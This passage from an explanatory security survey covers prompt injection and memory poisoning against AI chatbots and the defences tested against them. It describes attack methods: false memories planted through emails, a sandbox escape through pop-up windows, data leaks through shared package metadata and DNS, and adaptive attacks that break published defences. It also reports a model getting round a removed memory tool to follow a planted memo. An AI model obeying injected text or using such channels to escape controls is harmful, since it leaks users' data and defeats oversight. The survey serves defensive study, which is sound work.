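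The approval also has to happen outside the conversation. If the chatbot asks "Shall I remember that?", an attacker can attach a different memory to the user's answer. On OpenClaw, a command that waited for the user's "yes" got into memory almost four times as often as a plain command. The surrounding software could instead show the exact text to be saved and the document it came from, with a button to approve it.

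MPBench did not test user approval, and the other experiments in this section did not show memories to real users, so none of them measured how many false memories people would catch. The effort that approval takes depends on how the memory is created. Explicit requests to remember something are rare enough to confirm one by one. A summary of a two-hour conversation may contain thirty claims, and few people would check them all. ChatGPT also revises memories in the background, when the user may not be there to approve the changes.

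### Labels that follow a memory

Tracking the provenance of each memory would let software treat a stranger's claim with suspicion even if the claim looks true. But labelling each memory with its author is not enough, because assistants write new memories from old ones. For example, Nora's chatbot might read a stranger's email on Monday and repeat its claim in a summary of the week that it saves on Friday. The chatbot is the summary's author, so a check on who wrote the memory would find nothing wrong.

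*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a system that records this ancestry. Each memory carries a digital signature from whoever wrote it and a list of links to the earlier memories that influenced it. Each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for the strength of the influence. If every link between a stranger's text and a new memory is above a chosen threshold, the new memory inherits the "untrusted" label. The assistant may still recall that memory and use it in an answer, but software blocks it from sending money, writing a file or contacting an outside server if the reason for the action traces back to untrusted text.

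The guarantee therefore depends on estimating influence correctly. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight falls with each rewriting, so that after *K* steps it is

*w* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K* − 1).

After five steps, the weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 would work for one step but lose the label by the fifth, so the recommended threshold for chains of that length is 0.10 or less. A lower threshold also spreads the label to memories that the stranger's text barely affected, and the assistant would then refuse legitimate actions more often.

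MemLineage stopped all the attacks in three families of memory poisoning, while signatures without ancestry stopped only one family. Those tests used scripted attacks and no live model, so they show only that the mechanism works as designed. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks with a real model in a deliberately vulnerable setup. All six succeeded without the defence and none with it. With only six attacks, the true success rate against the defence could still be as high as 39%, assuming they were a random sample.

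Each check takes less than a millisecond, and usefulness did not drop in scripted tests. Daily use would be harder. For example, if a plumber emails Nora his new bank details, her chatbot could remember them but not pay him until she confirmed them herself. MemLineage can sometimes repair an action instead of refusing it, by substituting a value from a trusted source. However, it does little against a false memory that changes only advice, such as which insurer to choose, because no sensitive action takes place.

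The label also depends on how the software classifies text when it first arrives. MemLineage trusts what the user types. A prompt hidden in a "Summarize with AI" link arrives as if the user had typed it, so it would need a separate label. Wang and colleagues include shared workplace assistants among MemPoison's targets, and there the attacker may be a colleague with their own account. Wang and colleagues did not test MemPoison against MemLineage.

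### A limit on the chance of success

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) gives a mathematical bound on how often memory poisoning can succeed. In the first part of the defence, the server uses a secret key to sign each memory as the assistant saves it, and the assistant later ignores any memory without a valid signature. An attacker who has broken into the database but lacks the key has at most a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of forging a signature. In tests, signing reduced the success rate of attacks using unsigned memories from 93–100% to zero.

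That result does not apply to a stranger's email, because if Nora's chatbot saves a false fact from the email, the server signs it like any other memory. The second part of SMSR is meant for this case. It gives the model *k* memories drawn at random from a larger group of *m* candidates, instead of the few most relevant ones. It repeats this several times, and a judge model labels each resulting answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common label decides which answer the user sees.

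If *t* of the candidates are false, the chance that one draw contains none of them is

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one false memory among 20 candidates and five in each draw, *p* = 0.75. Over five draws, the chance that the false memory appears in three or more is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

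The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, just below the certified limit. In another test, where an attacker used conversation to get the agent itself to write the false memory, SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The limit weakens quickly against a persistent attacker. By the same formula, it rises to about 40% with two false memories among the 20 and 68% with three. It is also useful only if someone can estimate how many false memories there are.

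Each answer requires five runs of the model and five judgments. On ordinary questions, Sharma reports a usefulness of 90% with signatures alone and 85% with both parts. The loss of usefulness could be much larger for a personal assistant. SMSR's tests used company knowledge bases, where several memories may support the same answer. If Nora has mentioned only once that a tenant moved out, that true memory has a 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the draws, the same as a false one. The judge may also lack the information to determine which of two addresses for a tenant is correct.

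Sharma argues that defences need some record of where a memory came from, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant false statement that gets past a fixed content filter. The proof does not fully support this claim, since a filter that rejected every memory would stop every attack. But a useful filter has to accept plausible memories, and the Wi-Fi example shows why some of them will be false.

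### Checks when the assistant uses a memory

A false memory that gets into the store still has to influence an action, so the software has another chance to stop it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested several ways to do so. In the experiment, a user asks an agent to look up company rules and save any it finds. One document is a false compliance memo saying that all outgoing email must also go to an outside auditor. Two unrelated conversations follow, and then the user asks for a project email. All the tools were simulated, and the request to save rules made it easy to get the false rule saved.

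The simplest check was a note telling the model that the recalled memory had not been validated. It had no effect, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1 each leaked the email in all 50 runs. A firmer rule in the system prompt told the model to distrust memory and send email only to addresses the user had given in the current conversation. With this rule, GPT-5.1 leaked nothing in 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini ignored it every time. A provenance label is therefore much more dependable if ordinary software enforces it, as in MemLineage, than if the model only reads it.

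Leong also removed the tool for recalling memories. This stopped the attack on eight of nine open models, but the agents could no longer use what they had stored. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 got round the restriction in 74 of 99 runs by searching the company's documents, finding the original memo and following it.

A narrower defence left recall working but deleted any email address that the user had not typed in the current message. It reduced leaks from 100% to zero on the three models with interpretable results. An attacker could probably get past it by disguising the address, as Leong concedes. It would also delete the accountant's address from memory whenever Nora asked her chatbot to "send this to my accountant", even though she wants the chatbot to remember it.

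Tests of these defences used fixed attacks. Leong reports that another 2026 study, *Trojan Hippo*, used an automated search to keep improving a malicious email and reached success rates of 85–100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. Without further tuning, the same attack succeeded against GPT-5 in 70% of tests with one type of memory and 35% with another.

### When a stored memory did nothing

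Several models appeared to store a false memory without acting on it. Leong ran the auditor test on 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eighteen leaked the email at least once. Three others usually stored the auditor's address but never sent anything to it in 40 runs each.

The request in those runs was only to draft an email, and it included no news to report. The three models almost never sent an email to anyone. Leong then supplied the news and asked the models to email it.

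| Model | Stored the address, first test | Leaked when asked for a draft | Leaked when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 resisted every attack when the user asked for a draft, but failed every time when the request was slightly different. A product team that tested only drafts would have concluded that the model was safe.

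The wording of the stored memory seems to have mattered for the other two models. They leaked the email in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored a plain instruction to forward it. They never leaked it in the other 23, where they had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the address. This suggests that recording doubts in the memory itself is more useful than adding a general label at recall. However, the experiment does not show that the wording caused the difference, since a model that treats a rule as suspect when saving it may also do so later.

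In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed false memories over much longer periods. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna carried out a series of tasks, such as handling bank payments or Slack messages, and encountered one malicious text in the first task. The researchers repeated this with five memory systems, then had a model tune the malicious text to each one.

| Memory system | False memory stored | Supplied in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned attack |
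|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

With the untuned attack, the agent acted on the false memory in about a quarter of the tasks in which the system supplied it, and less often with Mem0. The researchers counted even a fragment of the malicious text as stored or supplied, which may explain part of the gap.

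Graphiti stored nearly everything but usually returned short facts about how things were related, which could leave out the attacker's instruction. Having many harmless conversations already in memory can protect a user, but not reliably. A history of about 50 such conversations affected Letta the most. In longer runs that mixed different kinds of work, it reduced the share of later tasks in which Letta supplied the false memory from 56% to 8%, and the agent never acted on it. With the same history in Memora, the false memory still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

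*MemPoison* suggests that a cautious model gives more protection when it decides what to save than when it only reads saved memories. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memories that other software had saved, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. On Hermes, where the model also decided what to save, it stored the false memory in 20% of attempts and acted on it in 12%. GPT-5.4 stored it in 83% of attempts, and four other models stored it every time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to safety training. They describe no attack on real users.

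### What users can do now

Nora cannot add MemLineage or SMSR to her chatbot, so she has to rely on its built-in controls. She can view or delete stored memories, switch memory off or use a temporary chat.

Looking through the list works best for spotting commands. She would notice an entry about copying leases to a stranger, but a false website for the deposit scheme would look like something she had once asked about. She should pay most attention to entries that contain an account, an address, a website or a recommended company, and check them against a source outside the chatbot. Claude's memory files are easier to check this way than ChatGPT's newer summary, which may be incomplete.

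Deleting one entry may not remove a false memory. In MemoryDojo's tuned attack on A-MEM, 63% of the tasks that received the false memory got it at least partly from entries that the agent had written or changed later. The original email or document can also plant the memory again, much as GPT-5.1 went back to the false memo when it could not use its memory. If Nora finds a false entry, she should delete the email or file it came from and the conversation in which the chatbot read it, then delete the entry and check again a few days later.

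Switching memory off blocks all four routes as long as it stays off, but the user loses everything useful the chatbot would have remembered. An injected instruction can still take effect in the current conversation, and a malicious calendar event can still take effect each time the chatbot reads the calendar. Switching memory off makes most sense for someone who lets a chatbot read a busy inbox and act without asking, and who seldom needs it to remember anything.

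A temporary chat has fewer drawbacks, but it is hard to use against a zero-click email, because Nora doesn't know which of the morning's twelve messages to keep out of memory. She would have to do the whole summary in a temporary chat, if her chatbot lets her use Gmail there.

For payments and confidential files, she can also type the recipient's details herself each time and tell the chatbot to use no others. GPT-5.1 followed a similar rule in every run, but that rule was in the system prompt, which models usually give more weight than a user's message. GPT-4.1-mini ignored the rule, so she should still check the recipient before the chatbot sends anything.

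## Defences that restrict outgoing connections

Filters and memory checks leave some chance that a stranger's text will influence the model, and an attacker can keep trying. If a filter catches 95% of injected emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one through. But if the chatbot has no way to send data out, the attacker can't use it to steal data, however many emails get past the filter.

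ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies this reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to extract data. Ordinary software turns the features off, so the restriction doesn't depend on whether the model recognises an attack. Willison (2026), whose lethal trifecta implies the same remedy, wrote that the mode "looks really good to me".

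### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI introduced the mode in February 2026 for organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. In June it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small companies that manage their own Business accounts. OpenAI intended the mode for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it.

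Several of the restricted features had carried data out in earlier attacks on ChatGPT.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Earlier attack that relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT reads only stored copies of pages | ZombieAgent |
| Images in replies | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web | SpAIware, AgentFlayer |
| Deep Research | Off | ShadowLeak |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off | None described here |
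| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user cannot give it network access | None described here |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off, though users can still upload files | None described here |

All four attacks became public before Lockdown Mode existed, so their discoverers could not test them against it.

When ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, the attacker's server receives no visit. This should stop letter-by-letter leaks through browsing, which OpenAI's ordinary rule for opening addresses does not fully prevent. However, search results may be old or missing. Nora could still ask about the council's rules on deposits, but she might get last year's version.

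OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features in ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its browser Atlas. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of the risks beside the setting, but the label doesn't block anything. OpenAI says it will remove a label once its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It also acknowledges that the industry has not yet fully addressed some of the risks of connecting a chatbot to the network. Users who leave Lockdown Mode off remain exposed to those risks.

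### Connected apps and memory in Lockdown Mode

On personal and small-business accounts, the mode stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or changing anything in an app when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported at the June launch that apps could still use data already synced to OpenAI, since searching that copy sends no request to an outside service. Nora's morning summary would therefore work only if ChatGPT had a synced copy of her mail.

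In larger organisations, administrators assign employees to a Lockdown Mode role and decide which apps, and which actions within them, those employees can use. The mode does not automatically switch off every app there, so the protection depends partly on the administrator's choices.

OpenAI advises administrators not to allow any action in an app they don't trust, or any action that changes something in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. A change that an outsider can see can leak data even when no web address is involved. For example, if an employee's ChatGPT can comment on a document shared with a supplier, an injected instruction could make it put a colleague's salary in a comment, where the supplier would read it. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky because it leaves nothing for an outsider to see, but reading still brings private data into the context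 window, and that data might then leak through another channel. Administrators would also have to repeat this assessment from time to time, because PromptArmor found that developers often add tools to existing apps.

Lockdown Mode does not change memory, so a stranger's document can presumably still plant a false memory. The risk grows when users turn the mode off, which they can do for a single chat. If Nora uploads a malicious price list on Monday with the mode on, the instruction it plants has few ways to send data out. When she turns the mode off on Thursday to use Deep Research, ChatGPT might supply that memory to a chat where those ways are available again. OpenAI's help page does not mention any safeguard against this.

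Lockdown Mode also does not change Codex's network access, so developers who use Codex have to restrict it separately. Help Net Security adds that turning on either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode turns off the other.

OpenAI says the mode should "substantially reduce" the risk of data theft, but gives no figure and does not guarantee that theft cannot happen. Its help page lists three remaining sources of risk: apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques.

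### A pop-up window outside the sandbox

In November 2026 the security company Check Point published a way to bypass Lockdown Mode using a feature missing from OpenAI's list of restrictions. When ChatGPT writes a web page for a user, this feature can show a preview inside the conversation. The user's browser or desktop app runs any code in the page when displaying it. OpenAI therefore put the preview in a sandbox, which kept the code away from the ChatGPT website's stored data and asked the user before the page contacted an outside server.

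The sandbox consisted of frames, which are web pages displayed inside other web pages. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the frames' permissions still allowed pop-up windows and let them escape the sandbox. Alexey Bukhteyev, the Check Point researcher who found the flaw, created another frame inside the preview. ChatGPT had not altered that frame's function for opening windows, so he could use it to open a window that neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted.

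OpenAI had thus tried to block pop-ups at a level that the page's own code could bypass, while the browser, whose restrictions the page could not override, was set to allow them. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that OpenAI fixed this on 18 September by removing the two permissions, and that Check Point repeated its test and found the technique no longer worked.

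Check Point demonstrated several uses of the flaw, each of which required its own conditions. According to Clubic, the attacker first had to get the victim to talk to a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured and shared online.

| Result | Further condition |
|---|---|
| The victim's messages go to the attacker's server | No click in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app |
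| A fake ChatGPT update offers malware | The victim clicks the download link |
| A fake login page collects the victim's password | The victim is logged out and enters the password |

The theft of messages needed no click because ChatGPT Classic opened a new window whenever a page requested one, whereas web browsers normally wait for the user to click something first. The victim would have seen no sign of the theft on screen. OpenAI has since released a newer desktop app and plans to shut down ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027.

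This version is one-click by the definition used for the other attacks, although Check Point calls it zero-click, because the victim has to act on the attacker's content by choosing to use the attacker's GPT. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* quotes Check Point as saying an attack might also start from a malicious prompt or a shared chat, "depending on the scenario". Clubic's description of the demonstrations mentions only the custom GPT.

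The amount of data at risk is smaller than some of the coverage suggests. TechRadar's headline refers to the user's "entire chat history", but Clubic describes the theft of messages sent to the malicious GPT. Those messages could still be sensitive, for example if someone had discussed a legal dispute with the GPT, and people who turn on Lockdown Mode are more likely than most to have sensitive data. None of these accounts describes an attack on a real user.

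A week before Check Point's disclosure, Parameter Labs described another flaw in the same preview feature. If a victim opened a shared ChatGPT conversation and clicked the preview once, the attacker's code ran as part of the ChatGPT website, inside the victim's logged-in session. This let the code make requests in the victim's name and take over the account. Check Point considers the two flaws separate, according to The Hacker News. In Check Point's attack, the code got out of the preview and could contact the internet, while in Parameter Labs' attack it gained the user's access to ChatGPT.

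### Data passed from one ChatGPT account to another

Check Point had already found an outgoing channel that did not lead to the internet. When ChatGPT analyses a spreadsheet, for instance, it may write a program and run it in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. Different users' containers could not communicate directly or freely reach the internet, but they could all reach the same internal service, which supplied packages, the ready-made software that many programs need.

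That service held information about the packages, called metadata, that containers from different accounts could share. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* explains that an attacker could use this metadata to send commands to a victim's session and receive the results. The title of Check Point's report, which OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) dates to 8 September, compares the metadata to a clipboard. Containers that are blocked from communicating directly can still exchange messages if they can write to the same metadata.

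Check Point's proof-of-concept attack began with an instruction planted in the victim's conversation. ChatGPT then retrieved information from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to a ChatGPT account that the attacker controlled, according to Gulf News. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data, or the victim's password, since ChatGPT used the access the victim had already given it. ChatGPT still answered the victim's question as usual. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point calls this a "coerced insider" and that OpenAI has closed the path the attack used. Check Point warns that other companies' chatbots may have similar weaknesses, but these accounts describe only its own demonstration.

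This finding shows that Lockdown Mode relies on the assumption that attackers are outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI presents cached browsing as safe because no live request leaves that network, but anyone can open a ChatGPT account, and the attacker in this demonstration collected the data from inside. Monitoring every connection between OpenAI and the internet would not have revealed a suspicious address.

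It is unclear how much Lockdown Mode would have helped. OpenAI does not list running code in a container among the mode's restrictions, so the shared service might have remained available. On a personal account, the mode's limits on live apps should have kept ChatGPT from reading the victim's current mail, but the attacker might still have obtained a file the victim had uploaded. In a workspace whose administrator had allowed Gmail, the attacker might have obtained the mail too.

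Another route led from the same kind of container to the public internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published in March, showed that a single malicious prompt or custom GPT could use it to leak messages and uploaded files. The containers could not open web pages directly, but the attack sent data through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address behind a name such as a website's. A domain's owner can run the server that handles lookups for names within it, so if a program looks up a name that contains a tenant's account number, that server receives the number. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already found the problem itself and fully deployed a fix on 20 February, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode.

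### The costs and limits of closing the exits

In all three of Check Point's attacks, the data left through a part of ChatGPT that runs code, using channels that were not obvious. A designer listing the ways data can leave a chatbot will think of web browsing, images and email, but is more likely to miss that a program can send data by requesting a software package or looking up a domain name. Each new feature may add another route. Rehberger had worried that an OpenAI developer might build a feature without the existing address check, and a restriction on outgoing data has the same weakness if it covers only the channels its designers know about.

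Closing a channel lasts longer than blocking a particular wording. After OpenAI removed the permissions for pop-ups, an attacker could not have restored them by rephrasing the prompt and would have had to find another route. A filter has to judge each new email correctly. Check Point's findings are therefore better evidence that OpenAI's list was incomplete than that restricting outgoing data is a poor idea.

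The approach takes useful features away from the user. Deep Research and Agent Mode are among the main reasons to use a chatbot for long tasks, and live access to apps makes it useful for a busy inbox. OpenAI advises that most people don't need the mode, partly because of this trade-off. Many users will therefore leave it off and go without its protection, including some who have connected an inbox full of confidential mail but don't see themselves as likely targets.

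Even a perfect block on outgoing data would not prevent other kinds of harm. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Nora might then type her details into a fake website, or send the attacker money, which was the purpose of the invoices that Barracuda found. In a managed workspace, an injected instruction could also make ChatGPT delete or overwrite files through an app that the administrator has allowed, without sending anything to the attacker.

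Nora could get much of the benefit of Lockdown Mode by keeping it on when she uploads leases or a stranger's documents and turning it off for a chat about paint prices that contains nothing private. Because memory can carry information between chats, using a temporary chat for the stranger's documents would be safer still.

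## Defences in the model and in the system's design

Lockdown Mode blocks the ways data can leave the chatbot, but it does not make the model harder to fool. Chatbot makers also train their models to resist injected instructions. Some researchers have instead redesigned the software around the model so that an attacker who fools the model gains little.

### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

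In this kind of training, developers give the model tasks in which an email, web page or tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. They reward it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. OpenAI produces many of the attacks with GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models.

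AI companies publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two results for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test. The table therefore uses Opus 5's results to approximate those of Opus 5.5. Schneier (2026) quotes the Opus 5 figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last row comes from an older browser test by Anthropic.

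| Model | Test | Could the attacker adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests, using GPT-Red | OpenAI does not say | 0.21% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company | No | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | No | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, with 100 attempts per environment | Yes | 8.0% of attempts, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |

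Training has helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, failed 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests, 18 times as often as Astra. OpenAI has retired its older injection test for connected apps because recent models get nearly everything right.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably used different sets of Gray Swan attacks or different settings, since Anthropic's card gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's card gave it 27.0%. The two companies' results therefore do not show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in Gray Swan's own comparison, at 2.3% across 15 attacks, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. A company that builds an email assistant on a model this vulnerable could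 lose nearly all of this protection.

An average can also hide weak spots. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.998¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

The measured 2.0% is lower, which suggests that the successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios where the model failed more than once. An attacker who found one of those scenarios would succeed much more often than the average rate implies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a similar concentration in Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, whose remaining weakness was mostly in tasks where it operates a computer through the screen.

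Some of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts in a browser without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what users face, the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. Anthropic warns in its summary for Opus 5.5 that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

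OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers a newer model than Astra. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's rates are shares of test attacks, not the chance of a breach in real use. Nora's risk depends on how many attackers write to her and what her chatbot can do.

### Why fixed attacks make a defence look safer

A fixed attack was usually written to fool an earlier system, and developers may have trained the new model on attacks like it. A real attacker, however, can study the new model and change the wording until the attack works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

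In their main automated attacks, a language model generated several wordings, and software tried each one on the defended system and scored how close it came to the attacker's goal. The best wordings became the starting point for the next round. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
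|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate classifier | Not given here | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Near zero | 95% |

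Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they tested them in different ways. But the change for Meta SecAlign is hard to dismiss, since the same model went from resisting nearly every attack to resisting almost none on the same set of simulated office tasks.

MELON runs the model a second time with instructions only to summarise what the tools returned. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the outside text must have caused it. The automated search broke MELON 76% of the time without information about this second run. When given that information, it wrote injections that had no effect while the model was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

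On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively found a working attack on every one.

The attackers in this study had some advantages over a stranger emailing Nora. They had ample computing power, and in the tests on detectors they could see the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. A stranger gets no such score from Nora's chatbot, but he can open his own account with the same chatbot, connect an inbox and practise until an email works.

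GPT-Red's training is closer to what the study recommends than Meta SecAlign's is. Nasr and colleagues write that training gave image-recognition models meaningful protection only when developers kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they had searched for. That makes OpenAI's 0.21% hard to interpret, because both the training and the test used GPT-Red's approach. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker not used in training wrote half the prompts, but OpenAI mentions no such precaution for injection.

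This may partly explain the Gray Swan result. A 0.21% chance per attempt would come to about 3% over 15 independent attempts, but Gray Swan's attacks on Astra reached 8.5%. The two tests used different tasks, so training is only one possible reason for the gap. In an earlier three-week Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time, including at least once against every model.

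### CaMeL and the request to send Bob a file

CaMeL is a design for an assistant that stays safe even when a prompt injection works on its model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Five of the paper's ten authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which did not test CaMeL.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. One plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL adds labels to every piece of data and checks those labels before each action.

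Suppose Nora asks her assistant to "send Bob the file he asked for". Bob is a builder whose request is somewhere in her inbox.

1. The planning model sees Nora's sentence and a list of tools, but none of her emails. It writes a short program: look up Bob's address in her contacts, find his latest email, extract the name of the file he wants, find that file in Drive, and send it to his address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time. When it reaches the line about the file's name, it gives Bob's email to the reading model, which can only return a value in the requested form. The model returns "damp survey".
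3. The software labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to see it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels, so the software knows that Bob's email influenced the choice of file.
4. Before sending, the software applies a rule for email, written in advance by a developer. If Nora has already shared the survey with Bob, it goes out. If not, the software asks her first.

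Suppose a stranger sends an email under Bob's name with an instruction to forward every lease to another address. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads this email can also send mail. In CaMeL, even if the instruction controls the reading model's output, that output can only fill the place where the program expects a file name. The program has no step for forwarding leases, and it takes the recipient's address from Nora's contacts.

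The stranger can still influence the result by making the reading model return "tenants' passports" as the file's name. Willison's original two-model proposal had this gap because a value chosen by an attacker could pass unchecked into a tool. CaMeL's software detects that Bob has no permission to read the passports and pauses for Nora's approval. If she approves without looking, she makes the serious mistake of sending copies of her tenants' passports to the real Bob, but the stranger gets nothing.

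### The guarantee, its limits and its price

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the rules forbid it. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the software enforces the rules and does not rely on a model to detect suspicious emails. The guarantee assumes that the software has no relevant bugs, that the labels are correct and that the developers' rules match what the user wants.

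This defence does not protect against false information. If Nora asks for a summary of a contractor's email, the reading model can return whatever summary the contractor planted in it. The software would not block that summary, because no data has gone to the wrong place.

The program's behaviour can also leak information. Suppose a program opens a web page once for each overdue tenant. The address contains no private data, but the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many tenants are overdue. ZombieAgent similarly leaked data through its choice of fixed addresses. In CaMeL's stricter mode, every action inside a loop or condition inherits the labels of the data that controls that loop or condition. This prevents some of these leaks but also blocks more legitimate actions.

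Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, while an undefended assistant completed 84%. The gap is small for such strong protection, but AgentDojo has few tools and its tasks are mostly short.

Many of the harder cases are requests whose steps depend on what the assistant reads. If Nora asks her assistant to do whatever the plumber asks for in an email, the planning model cannot write a useful program, because it must not see the email. An undefended assistant could do the job, but it could also follow any other instructions in the email.

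CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary assistant on the median task, which makes it slower and more expensive. The larger burden would probably fall on developers, who need a rule for every tool that can change or send something. Connected apps often gain new tools, as PromptArmor found. Someone would have to decide who may receive each one's output, and a careless rule would weaken the guarantee without any visible sign.

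CaMeL's planning model is safe because it receives text only from the user and the developer. If a chatbot adds memories to that text, as ChatGPT does in ordinary conversations, a planted preference about where to send files could change the plan itself. The designer would have to label memories with their provenance and treat them as untrusted data, or give the planning model only the memories Nora had typed herself. A prompt hidden in a "Summarize with AI" link would be even more dangerous, because the planning model would receive it as her request.

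### Successors and use in products

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, published in January 2026, extends the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These assistants normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last, which seems to rule out planning before any untrusted text appears. In the paper's version, the planning model writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen, such as a login page or an error message.

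On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. CaMeL lost much less on AgentDojo, where it kept about 92% (77/84). The design also has a new weakness, which the researchers call branch steering. An attacker cannot add steps to the plan but can use a misleading button on a web page to make the assistant take a branch that the plan allows and the user would not have wanted.

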